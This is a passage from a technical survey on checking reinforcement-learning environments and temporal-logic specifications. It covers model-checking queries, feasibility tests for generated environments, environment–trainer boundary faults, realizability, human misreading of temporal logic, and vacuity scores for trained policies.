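Qa comes first because Qb, Qc and Qd use only the integer copy. If Qa shows that the copy is inaccurate, a path or shield that is safe in the copy may be unsafe for the continuous car. Extending the time limit can fix a failure of Qc but not of Qb, since a longer run only gives the car more time to collide.

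A failure of Qb or Qc also applies only to the actions in the model. The car may have no safe path with nine possible turning rates but have one with 81. To limit the computation needed for the search, Gu suggests starting with long decision periods and a normal sensing period. If Qd finds a shield, the designer can split the task at the decision points and use reinforcement learning to refine each part separately.

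### The sensing experiment

Gu demonstrated the problem of inaccurate sensing in one scenario. A car enters an intersection, turns left and drives to a goal area. A distance of less than TD to an obstacle counts as a collision, and less than 3·TD counts as unsafe. To create a fault, Gu cut the stored numbers from four decimal places to one and lengthened the sensing period to two time units. UPPAAL then computed a shield, and Gu simulated the shielded car 100 times in each of three settings.

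In two of the settings, the car sometimes came closer than 3·TD to an obstacle, even though the shield controlled it. This never happened in the third setting, which Gu used for the training experiments.

By these definitions, a car can come within 3·TD without colliding, and the shield rules out only collisions, so the near misses alone do not contradict its guarantee. They disappeared when the settings changed, which is the evidence that coarse sensing caused them. Even with the new settings, 100 runs without a near miss are compatible with a near-miss rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

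Qb and Qc together took less than 3 seconds on a laptop, while computing the shield took 34.8 seconds. Both queries succeed as soon as the search finds one suitable path, but a negative answer requires searching every reachable state. Qb must have held in this scenario because a shield exists, so its time was measured on the easier case. Training in the same scenario took between 15 and 311 seconds, so a negative answer would have saved about five minutes at most. The experiment included no scenario in which Qb or Qc failed and covered only one intersection, so it doesn't show how often the queries would prevent a hopeless training run.

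### Impossible tasks in generated environments

Better evidence on how common impossible tasks are comes from environments that language models generate in bulk. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites for training agents that shop, book and fill in forms. Each task has a completion condition that a program can check against the site's database. To test whether a task is feasible, they run a breadth-first search:

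1. Start from the task's initial state.
2. Try every available action in every state found so far, and keep any new states that result.
3. Stop with a solution if a state satisfies the completion condition.
4. Report the task as blocked if the search reaches its limit on the number of actions.

Zhang and colleagues call this bounded trace analysis. It is the same computation as a reachability query such as `E<> goal()` with a limit on the length of the run. The search executes its actions in the simulator where the agent will train, so it also avoids the mismatch that can exist between a handwritten model and the simulator. "Blocked" means only that no solution exists within the limit.

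Only 48.6 per cent of the 6,842 tasks on the original sites were feasible. One infeasible task was to order a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another, the route to the shopping cart was missing, and the "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the cart. The task counted as complete when the order's status became "placed", but no button could set that status, so no policy could succeed, as with the faulty doorway.

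Simple rules, such as tests for broken links and invalid database fields, raised the share of feasible tasks only to 53.2 per cent. Each page can be valid even when the steps across several pages do not fit together. The full method adds language models that look for defects and a program that repairs them. It continues until every task has a working solution or the repairs run out, and it raised the share to 94.8 per cent.

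The repairs also improved learning. Zhang and colleagues trained small agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and tested them on sites held out of training. The agents succeeded in 58.7 per cent of tasks after the full procedure and 38.5 per cent when it omitted the feasibility check. To compare types of defect, the researchers put individual defects back into repaired sites. Content errors, such as malformed prices, were the most common on the original sites but often did little harm. Missing buttons and unsatisfiable completion conditions were rarer but reduced success the most. An agent on a site with either defect receives a failure signal however well it acts, so it learns to avoid behaviour that would be right elsewhere.

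Because the repair program works towards passing the feasibility check, its pass rate could overstate how many tasks are feasible. Zhang and colleagues wrote a second search program that the repair process did not use, and it found 92.9 per cent of a sample of 720 tasks feasible. When they replayed 240 tasks themselves, 91.7 per cent worked. These results make it unlikely that most of the improvement is an artefact, although the same team carried out the audit.

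Other systems for generating environments use a test that takes less computation, in which the generator must supply a solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) admits an environment to training only if its reference solution earns a reward of 1. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also requires the reward to be 0 in the initial state, which excludes tasks that are complete before the agent acts. *RoMA* (2026), on simulated robot tasks, adds failure cases, such as a half-finished job, that the success test must reject. Its tests led to revisions in 20.1 per cent of the environments.

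One working solution proves that a task is feasible, just as one path is enough for Qc. A failed reference solution proves much less, because another solution might work. To show that a task is impossible, a program has to search all the alternatives, at least up to some limit.

*pyRDDLGym* (2022) instead generates the training environment from a description in RDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Developers can then verify the logic of that description rather than reconstruct a model from finished code. An error in the generating program could still make the environment differ from the description.

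### Faults between the environment and the trainer

An agent can also train on wrong data even when the environment's rules are correct. The trainer, the program that collects experience and updates the policy, often runs separately from the environment, sometimes on another machine. Code between them carries the observations, actions and rewards. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, injected faults into this exchange and tested which checks detected them.

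Gou and Lu used four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and pushing an object with a robot arm, and trained every agent with PPO. A fault might replace a value with zero, repeat the value from the previous step, round it, or report the end of an episode at the wrong time. Each fault affected anywhere from one to all of the values it could reach, and they repeated each run with three random seeds.

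| Check | What it compares | Result for boundary faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gain threshold | Improvement during training with a fixed minimum | Caught at most one run in ten, unless every value was wrong |
| Seed spread | Final return with ten fault-free runs | Caught at most 21 per cent, unless every value was wrong |
| Episode record | The trainer's log with episode totals kept at the environment | Caught many reward and episode-end faults, but missed wrong observations and actions |
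| Step ledger | Both sides' records of every step | Caught every fault in 585 runs |

Even when a fault affected every value, the gain threshold caught only 33 to 48 per cent of runs, depending on the task. Learning curves are a weak test because fault-free runs differ so much. In the pendulum task, changing one value moved the final return by a median of 15, while the standard deviation between fault-free seeds was 11. In the other three tasks, the final return varied more between seeds than it typically moved when one value was changed.

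Gou and Lu also ran each final policy for 50 episodes in a fresh, fault-free environment. This test did not reveal the fault in 723 of the 728 boundary-fault runs that had passed both learning-curve checks, because their policies scored no more than three standard deviations below the fault-free average.

The faults made little difference to how well these particular agents performed. But the four tasks give frequent rewards, and Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold for sparse rewards, long tasks or real robots. The faults also corrupt the record of the experiment. When every reward in the pendulum task became zero on its way to the trainer, the logged return was 0, the best possible score, although the policies actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. A smaller reward fault that affects only one of two algorithms being compared could look like a real difference between them.

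Such faults occur in widely used software. In one mode of version 1.3 of the Gymnasium library, the statistics omitted the first reward of every episode except an environment's first. Gou and Lu exposed this with an environment that gives rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive steps and then ends. Every episode should have a return of 15 and a length of 5, but four of the six were logged with a return of 14 and a length of 4. Version 1.4 corrected the error. Another library, PettingZoo 1.22, converted some continuous actions to integers, much as integer division turns the doorway's 0.1 into 0.

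The step ledger records each step twice. The environment's record contains the observation it gave, the action it received and the result it returned. The trainer's record contains what it sent and received. A program compares the two. Gou and Lu define a boundary fault as a difference between the two sides, so a correct ledger has to find it. The 585 runs therefore test the implementation more than the idea. The ledger also identified the step and value where each fault began, raised no false alarms, and added a median of 3 per cent to training time in the pendulum task.

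A step ledger and a model check cover different faults, as three versions of the doorway illustrate:

| Fault in the doorway | `Pmax=? [F "passed"]` on the environment's code | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The code sets p to 0 | 0, so it reveals the fault | No difference, because both sides record a closed door |
| The environment returns 9 for passing, but the trainer receives −1 | 0.995, as intended | A difference the first time the robot passes |
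| The environment's code sets the bonus for passing to 0 | 0.995, as intended | No difference, because both sides record −1 |

Neither check finds the missing bonus, because leaving it out does not change the probability of passing or whether the two records agree. A query for the highest expected return would find it, since the result would be −9.95 instead of 0.

*Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes real faults of this kind in an electric-vehicle charging simulator. A scaling mismatch in the code silently set one part of the reward to zero. Every second, the code also re-evaluated vehicles that could not get a place at a charging station, and each time it counted a new rejection and added another negative reward to the training data. A model built from this code would contain the repeated rejections, but a model checker would report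 them only if someone had written a requirement that they violate, such as "at most one rejection per request".

The simulator also used one random number generator for both station failures and the agent's random choices. One type of agent drew up to 64 numbers per learning step and a simpler one drew only one, so the two faced different station failures even with the same seed. Each sequence of failures still had the right probabilities, so model checking would not reveal the fault, and a step ledger would show the same events on both sides. The fault can be found only by comparing the station failures in two runs that should have been identical.

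## Checking that a specification can be met and says what was meant

The doorway query exposed the coding error because F passed was the right requirement. A requirement can itself be wrong, in four ways that call for different checks:

| Fault | Example at the doorway | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The formula contradicts itself | G ¬push ∧ F push | Satisfiability: does any run make the formula true? |
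| No strategy can guarantee it | F passed, if the door may stay closed forever | Realizability: can the agent make it true whatever the environment does? |
| It means something else | ¬push U open, written by someone who would also accept waiting forever | Look at runs that satisfy it and runs that violate it |
| Its labels are on the wrong states | "passed" on every state in which the episode has ended | Query the labels themselves |

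### Contradictory formulas

A formula φ is satisfiable if at least one run makes it true. A model checker can test this without a model of the environment by checking whether ¬φ holds on every run of a model that permits all sequences of labels. If it does, φ is unsatisfiable; otherwise, the counterexample is a run that satisfies φ. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for signal temporal logic (STL), which adds real-valued signals and time bounds. For example, the STL formula G[0,10] (distance > 2) means the distance stays above 2 for the next ten time units.

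Contradictions often arise between requirements that look harmless separately. Suppose a robot must reach the door within five seconds and stay at the charger for ten. The formula F[0,5] at_door ∧ G[0,10] at_charger is satisfiable, because nothing in it prevents both labels from holding at once. It becomes unsatisfiable only when the author adds that the robot can't be in both places at the same time.

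A more subtle example comes from *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of G, F, U and X. Participants often wrote the formula (G red) U ¬red by mistake, where red means that the light is on. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but under the standard definition of U it is true whenever the light is off at the first step, because G red then never has to hold. If the light starts on, the formula requires it both to stay on forever and to go off at some point, which is impossible. The formula is therefore equivalent to ¬red. It would pass a satisfiability check on its own, and would fail only if the specification also required the light to start on.

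### Realizability as a game

A formula may be satisfiable even if the agent can't guarantee it, because a satisfiability check only looks for one run that satisfies the formula, even if that run depends on helpful choices by the environment. A realizability checker splits the variables between the environment and the agent and treats them as players in a game. In each turn, the environment chooses values for its variables and the agent responds with values for its own. The agent wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula, and the specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment chooses.

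At the doorway, F passed is satisfiable but not realizable, because the environment can keep the door closed forever. But the game ignores probabilities, so an unrealizable specification can still be a reasonable learning task. With p = 0.1 and no time limit, waiting succeeds with probability 1. The author can also add the missing assumption that the door eventually opens, which gives (F open) → F passed. This specification is realizable, since the robot only has to wait.

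Deciding realizability for LTL in general takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Georgescu and colleagues use a fragment called GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1), for which polynomial-time algorithms exist. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees". Each side may contain conditions on the initial state, rules for every step (G), and goals that must recur forever (GF).

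A failed realizability check can reveal an assumption that the author never wrote down. Georgescu and colleagues added a guarantee to their mine-pump example that high water always eventually clears. The specification became unrealizable, because the environment could keep methane present forever and so keep the pump off. They added the assumption

GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane),

which means that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row, again and again. Two steps are needed because the specification assumes that high water clears after two consecutive steps of pumping. No finite run can violate this new assumption, so a monitor can only warn that a methane-free period is overdue.

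### Explaining why a specification is unrealizable

The answer "unrealizable" doesn't tell the author what to change. The environment's winning strategy contains the reason, but it can be large and hard to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for a short explanation instead. In their example, the environment picks an integer x at each step, the agent responds with an integer y, and two rules always apply:

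- If x < 2, then y > 1 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x at the same step.

The environment wins by playing x = 1 and then x = 2. At the second step, y must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no such integer exists. The explanation is just those two values of x.

To find it, Rodríguez and colleagues write out the specification for k steps and ask a solver whether the environment has a sequence of moves that defeats every response. For k = 2 the question is

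∃x₀, x₁ ∀y₀, y₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the rules at steps 0 and 1. Any obligation that falls after the last step counts as satisfied. With k = 1 there is no solution, since the agent can always choose a y below x. With k = 2 the solver can return x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. A solution proves that the specification is unrealizable, whereas a failed search leaves open whether a longer sequence would work.

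The explanation also suggests a repair, which is to let y be a real number. The two rules conflict because y must be an integer. Without that restriction, y = 1.5 would satisfy both, and the specification would be realizable.

Some specifications have no explanation this simple. Suppose a robot enters the left or right corridor, a vehicle then enters one of them, and the two must not meet. The robot can avoid a vehicle that always goes left by going right, but it can't avoid one that copies its choice. Rodríguez and colleagues call this a conditional explanation, because the environment's move depends on what the agent did before. The solver's query then alternates quantifiers between the players (∃∀∃∀), so that the environment's moves can depend on earlier ones. For a given k, the search finds a conditional explanation whenever the environment can win within k steps, but an unconditional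 one may not exist.

### A query that can mean something else

A specification can be realizable and still differ from what its author had in mind. Query Qc, from Gu's checks for driving scenarios, is an example:

`E<> !collide() && !offroad() && goal()`

Gu reads it as asking for a safe path to the goal, but the formula requires safety only on arrival.

For example, a road could have three positions: the start, an obstacle that fills the road, and the goal. If the model lets the car drive through the obstacle, the car arrives at the goal, on the road and no longer touching anything, so Qc holds. The query for a safe path, Qb, also holds and a safety strategy exists, because the car can stay at the start forever. Every check on the scenario succeeds, although no safe route to the goal exists.

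The intended requirement needs an "until". With safe as an abbreviation for ¬collide ∧ ¬offroad, it is

E [ safe U (safe ∧ goal) ],

which means that on some run the car is safe at every step up to and including its arrival. The run through the obstacle violates this formula at its second step. UPPAAL's ordinary exhaustive queries have no until operator, but a modeller can get the same result with memory. A variable `crashed` becomes true at the first collision or departure from the road and never changes back, and the query becomes `E<> goal() && !crashed`.

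As printed, Qc has the intended meaning if the model's `collide()` function remembers earlier collisions or if a collision ends the run. Gu describes the function as judging whether a collision "ever happens". Gu's reward design includes a transition that penalises a collision and then returns to the same state, which suggests that runs can continue after one. The ambiguity affects only positive answers, because if even the weaker query fails, no safe route exists under either reading.

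### Labels on the wrong states

A correct formula gives wrong answers if its labels are wrong. Suppose the doorway's programmer attaches "passed" to every state in which the episode has ended. Every episode ends within 50 steps, so F passed holds with probability 1 under every policy, including one that pushes at once and collides. The query `Pmax=? [F "passed"]` then returns 1 even when p is 0, so it doesn't reveal the environment error.

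Queries about the labels can find such mistakes:

- `Pmax=? [F ("passed" & "collision")]` should return 0, because the two outcomes exclude each other. With the wrong label it returns 1.
- `E<> passed` should hold. If it fails, either the label is missing or the state is unreachable.
- `A[] (passed imply x > door)` compares the label with the robot's coordinate. It should hold in every reachable state.

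These queries compare one definition with another, so they miss a mistake that both definitions share. Timing can also make a label wrong. For example, Gu's `collide()` stays false when a collision happens between two sensor readings.

### How well people read temporal logic

For the remaining fault, a wrong meaning, the usual check is for a person to read the formula. Greenman and colleagues tested this skill in four survey rounds between 2020 and 2022. They used the first, with 90 students, to collect typical mistakes. The later rounds involved 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The share of wrong answers depended on the direction of translation:

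| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. In the mine-pump example, methane → X ¬pump without a G is a rule for the first step only, so the pump may run in methane at any later time. Participants made the same mistake when reading formulas. They took red → XXX red as a rule for the whole run, although it concerns only the first step and the one three steps later.

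"Until" caused trouble in both directions. About half of the 57 students read x U y as if y might never happen. That is the meaning of a different operator, weak until (W). At the doorway, "do not push until the door opens" could be either ¬push U open or ¬push W open, and the choice changes the result:

| Formula | Pmax with p = 0.1 | Pmax with p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬push U open | 0.995 | 0 |
| ¬push W open | 1 | 1 |

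A robot that waits forever satisfies the weak version, so that version would never reveal the broken door.

Other participants thought that x must become false when y becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses these two readings of x U y in slides on turning the misconceptions into teaching material. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to runs that end, as training episodes do. Some formulas change meaning on these runs. For example, GF x means that x recurs forever on an infinite run, but only that x holds at the last step on a finite one.

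Understanding each operator is still not enough to judge a whole specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to do this for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
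- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three options would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about the dangerous ones that allowed a loss.

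Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy among the three formats. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. All participants were new to the task, so practice might improve these results. Still, there was already little evidence that people can check such formulas by reading them. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

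In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples. In a similar game, each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. Before answering, two groups had to draw either three winning runs to support "valid" or one losing run to support "invalid". One of these groups also learned immediately whether a run met the specification.

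| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and these figures exclude eight people who gave up. The overall accuracy of 65 per cent is not evidence of progress since the earlier study, because guessing between two answers gives 50 per cent.

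The runs people drew help explain the errors. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that satisfied it. They apparently understood the formula well enough to follow it, found some winning runs, and concluded that all runs would win. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

A model checker searches in the same way. If the intention is available as a formula, such as "win", the tool looks for a run that satisfies the specification and violates the intention. Hurley and colleagues could score their participants only because the intention was this simple. When the intention exists only in the author's head, a tool can still generate example runs for the author to compare with what they meant. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes such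 a tool, STL Debugger. The researchers found it useful for formalising dangerous traffic situations even though they had a background in logic, but this was their experience and not the result of a controlled test.

### Translating prose into formulas

Language models can now write the formula from an English description. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that this still requires accurate human supervision, because the models make errors. If supervision means reading the formula, the studies above suggest that people will miss many of these errors. Automatic checks catch only some of them. For example, translating "do not push until the door opens" into ¬push W open gives a formula that is grammatical, satisfiable and realizable, but it is wrong if the author meant that the door must eventually open.

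*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the user to read formulas. The program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and shows the user example runs. The user labels each run as acceptable or unacceptable and, if they can, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate inconsistent with it. If each label removed half of the candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to one.

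The efficiency of such a method depends on which runs the user sees. A run on which all candidates agree does not help choose between them. To separate two formulas φ and ψ, a satisfiability checker can search for a run that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ψ ∧ ¬φ. For the two readings of Qc, it could return the run from the start through the obstacle to the goal. A user who rejects that run has chosen the "until" version without seeing either formula. The labels must still be correct, and the candidates must include the right formula.

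### Refining a specification that is hard to learn

Some specifications have the right meaning but give a learning algorithm too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that makes such specifications more detailed. AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a language that builds tasks from instructions to reach a region while staying within a safe region. Tasks can be combined in sequence or as alternatives.

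AutoSpec represents a specification as a graph. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another safely. A learning algorithm trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec samples its runs and tries four refinements in order:

| Refinement | Problem | Change to the specification |
|---|---|---|
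| SeqRefine | The target or safe region is too broad | Keep only the part of the target that runs have reached, and exclude areas where runs became unsafe |
| AddRefine | The path is too long to learn at once | Add an intermediate region around the midpoints of successful runs |
| PastRefine | Some starting states lead to failure | Separate successful from failed starting states with a hyperplane, and keep the successful side |
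| OrRefine | The direct path is blocked | Go through another region that is already in the graph |

SeqRefine keeps only the part of the target region that lies within the convex hull of the states that successful runs reached there, meaning the smallest convex region that contains all those states. It also removes from the safe region the convex hull of the last few states of the unsafe runs.

Ambadkar and colleagues tested each refinement in a nine-room environment built to contain the problem that the refinement was designed to fix. In one test, the target included a blocked room that the agent couldn't leave. SeqRefine removed that room, and the success rate rose from 15 to 85 per cent. In another, the shortest route led through a dangerous passage, and excluding it raised success from 30 to 75 per cent. AddRefine raised success from 20 to 90 per cent on a long route, and PastRefine from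 40 to 80 per cent. These tests show that each refinement can fix its intended problem, but not how often such problems occur.

In a more demanding test, the researchers generated 100-room environments with random walls and regions. AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 per cent, and the average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. The result depends on the learning algorithm. This test used DiRL, which explores one edge thoroughly before moving to the next. In a fixed 100-room environment, another algorithm, LSTS, spread its exploration over all edges and never succeeded on some of them. AutoSpec then had no successful runs to learn from and could not refine the specification.

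Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Refinement therefore can't raise Pmax, the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the specification. AutoSpec can make a good policy easier to find, but if Pmax is 0 for the original specification, it remains 0 after refinement.

AutoSpec also cannot restore behaviour that the original specification wrongly excluded. If the author wrote ¬push U open but would accept a robot that waits forever, every refinement will still reject that robot. If the original allows too much, a refinement might exclude some unwanted runs, but only by accident, because AutoSpec refines a specification when learning fails, not when it differs from what the author meant. If every finished episode is labelled "passed", a robot that collides immediately has a success rate of 100 per cent,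 so AutoSpec would not refine the specification.

### Weakening a specification that cannot be met

After a run breaks an assumption, the GR(1) repair program of Georgescu and colleagues weakens the specification's assumptions and then, if necessary, its guarantees. To find weaker guarantees, it obtains a strategy with which the environment can defeat the current ones, repeating this until the specification is realizable. Georgescu and colleagues state that any run that satisfied the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones, and that the same is true of the guarantees.

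The repair can only weaken the guarantees, so it can't exclude behaviour that the original permitted. AutoSpec has the opposite limitation. If whoever wrote the mine-pump specification forgot to forbid pumping in methane, no repair would add that rule. The program could even weaken a guarantee until it is always true, although it tries smaller changes first.

The specification as a whole is an implication, however, and weakening its assumptions makes it stronger, because the agent must then meet its guarantees in more situations. The overall effect depends on the case. When high water and methane occurred together in the mine, the repair removed the assumption that they never do and changed the first guarantee:

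- Before: G(highwater → X pump)
- After: G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The two formulas are equivalent as long as high water and methane never coincide, as the old specification assumed. The repaired specification also covers the case in which they do coincide. It implies the original, as in AutoSpec.

In the second case study, the video game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine that must rescue divers without running out of oxygen. The original specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two units per step once it reached 48. The repair removed this assumption and kept the requirement never to run out of oxygen, but it also deleted two of the requirements to keep rescuing divers. A submarine that never makes those rescues now satisfies the specification even when its oxygen falls at the normal rate. A narrower repair could have waived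 the two requirements only when oxygen falls faster.

The experiments measured how well agents met the requirements that survived:

| Shield in the changed environment | Mine pump: success | Mine pump: reward | Seaquest: success | Seaquest: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the original specification | 0% | −747 | 0% | 0 |
| Repaired during the run | 100% | −765 | 100% | 59 |

"Success" means satisfying the repaired guarantees in the mine pump and never running out of oxygen in Seaquest, whether or not the agent rescues anyone. A score of 100 per cent therefore shows that the repaired shield enforced these requirements, but not that the repair kept the right ones.

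Weakening either of the mine pump's two guarantees would have made the specification realizable, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to weaken. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rule about high water because they consider running the pump in methane more dangerous than leaving the water high.

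## Checking whether each part of a specification mattered

A policy can satisfy a correctly written specification on every run without ever facing the situation that one of its clauses governs. At the doorway, a natural clause is "whenever the door opens, the robot eventually passes":

G(open → F passed)

In the faulty version, where p is 0, a robot that always waits satisfies this clause with probability 1 because the door never opens. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which part of the specification has no effect on whether the specification is satisfied. A developer could easily end up with such a robot by raising the collision penalty to 100 or adding a shield that forbids pushing. A test report would then show no collisions and perfect compliance with the clause.

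### Vacuity in hardware verification

A model checker returns a counterexample when a requirement fails, but most tools give no explanation when it holds, as Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. Hardware engineers noticed this problem first, and Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, credit Beer and colleagues with the first formal treatment of it, in the 1990s. Beer and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

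Kupferman and Vardi's test replaces one part of the formula with whichever constant makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, and then checks the formula again. If it still holds, the replaced part did no work. The constant is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. The left side of an arrow counts as negated, because a → b means ¬a ∨ b. The doorway clause therefore has two harder versions:

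| Part replaced | Constant | Harder formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| passed | false | G ¬open | The door never opens |
| open | true | G F passed | Every episode ends with the robot through the door |

In the faulty doorway, the waiting robot satisfies G ¬open on every run, so "passed" has no effect on the result. In the intended version, where p is 0.1, the robot violates G ¬open as soon as the door opens, so "passed" matters. But in this version the robot also satisfies G F passed in 99.5 per cent of episodes, so the condition "open" hardly matters. The robot is doing more than the clause requires, which is not a fault.

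Engineers who use these tools also do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem, according to *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015). The paper concentrates on "temporal antecedent failure", the temporal-logic version of an implication whose condition never becomes true. Ben-David and colleagues have found that this type, which includes the faulty doorway, always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

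Some formulas contain a useless part whatever system they describe. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives this one, about a car:

F[0,10] (speed > 100 ∨ F[0,10] speed > 80)

A car that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80, so deleting "speed > 100" changes nothing. A checker detects this only if it accounts for how the two conditions are related, rather than treating them as independent labels. The same paper checked 87 specifications from a user study with 30 people. Five were contradictory or always true, and nine of the rest contained a clause that the other clauses implied. Of the remaining 73, five had a vacuous part.

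Rewriting a formula without changing its meaning can also change the result of a vacuity test, and *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) criticises the usual definitions for this. For example, G ¬collision is equivalent to G(¬collision ∧ (¬collision ∨ open)), but only the longer version contains a useless "open". Parts of a formula can also interact, which Gurfinkel and Chechik study in *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*. A robot that passes an open door satisfies F open ∨ F passed, and it still does if either half is replaced with "false", but not if both are. Vacuity checking is nevertheless now a standard step in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), which found the same fault in 47 programs that check the work of AI agents.

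### A vacuity score for policies

Ball and Kupferman extend vacuity from model checking to testing. They call it strong if the system itself makes part of the specification irrelevant, and weak if that part played no role in the tests that were run. Weak vacuity may mean only that more tests are needed. For example, if the doorway's p were 0.001, there would be a 37 per cent chance that it never opened during 20 test episodes of a waiting robot.

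Reinforcement learning adds another possible cause, because the agent may have learned to avoid the situation. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proposes an audit that separates these causes. It asks three questions about a trained policy and one part of its specification:

1. Did the policy satisfy the specification?
2. Did that part matter on the successful runs?
3. What explains the answer?

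Let φ be the specification, ψ the part under examination, and φ⁺ the harder formula after the replacement. The conditional vacuity score of a policy π is

V_ψ(π) = 1 − Pr[run violates φ⁺ | run satisfies φ].

The score ranges from 0, when every successful run needed ψ, to 1, when none did. Since every run that satisfies φ⁺ also satisfies φ, the score equals Pr[φ⁺] / Pr[φ], which a model checker can compute with two queries on the induced Markov chain.

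For the doorway, take "never collide, and whenever the door opens, eventually pass" as the specification and "passed" as the part to examine:

- φ = G ¬collision ∧ G(open → F passed)
- φ⁺ = G ¬collision ∧ G ¬open

| Policy | p | Pr[φ] | Pr[φ⁺] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push at once | either | 0 | 0 | undefined |

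Both waiting robots satisfy the specification with probability 1, and only the score distinguishes them. The pushing robot has no successful runs, so the audit stops at the first question.

The score can also be estimated from recorded runs. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) tracks when an agent triggers and completes each rule. In one game, the agent should open a door after collecting a key, written G(key → F open_door). After 20 training iterations, the agent reached the key in 21 of 25 test runs but opened the door in only one of them. The rule therefore held on five runs, four of them vacuously because the agent never reached the key, which gives a score of 0.8. A success rate of 20 per cent would overstate how well the agent had learned the rule.

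### The environmental floor

A policy may have a high vacuity score because the environment left it no alternative. Bacchiani therefore computes an environmental floor, V_ψ^min(η), the lowest score any policy can achieve while satisfying the specification with probability at least η. A policy's score minus this floor is the vacuity that the environment did not force.

At the faulty doorway, the floor is 1 because no policy can make the door open. The waiting robot's score is also 1, so the difference is 0 and the cause lies in the environment. The developer still has to recognise that a door that never opens is a mistake, because the floor doesn't show whether the environment is supposed to be like that.

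Bacchiani's main example does have an alternative. In FrozenLake, a standard grid environment, an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The specification adds a rule about two labelled squares:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal safely in eight moves. One visits "act" and later "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the specification and earn the same return, but the score for "reset" is 0 on the first route and 1 on the second. The floor is 0, so an agent that takes the second route has avoided the rule without being forced to.

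To find the floor, Bacchiani can use linear programming. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in each state and taking each action at each step, and both Pr[φ] and Pr[φ⁺] are sums of such probabilities. For a trial value v, a solver checks whether some policy satisfies

Pr[φ] ≥ η and Pr[φ⁺] ≤ v · Pr[φ].

If one does, the floor is at most v; otherwise it is higher. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values brings v as close to the floor as needed.

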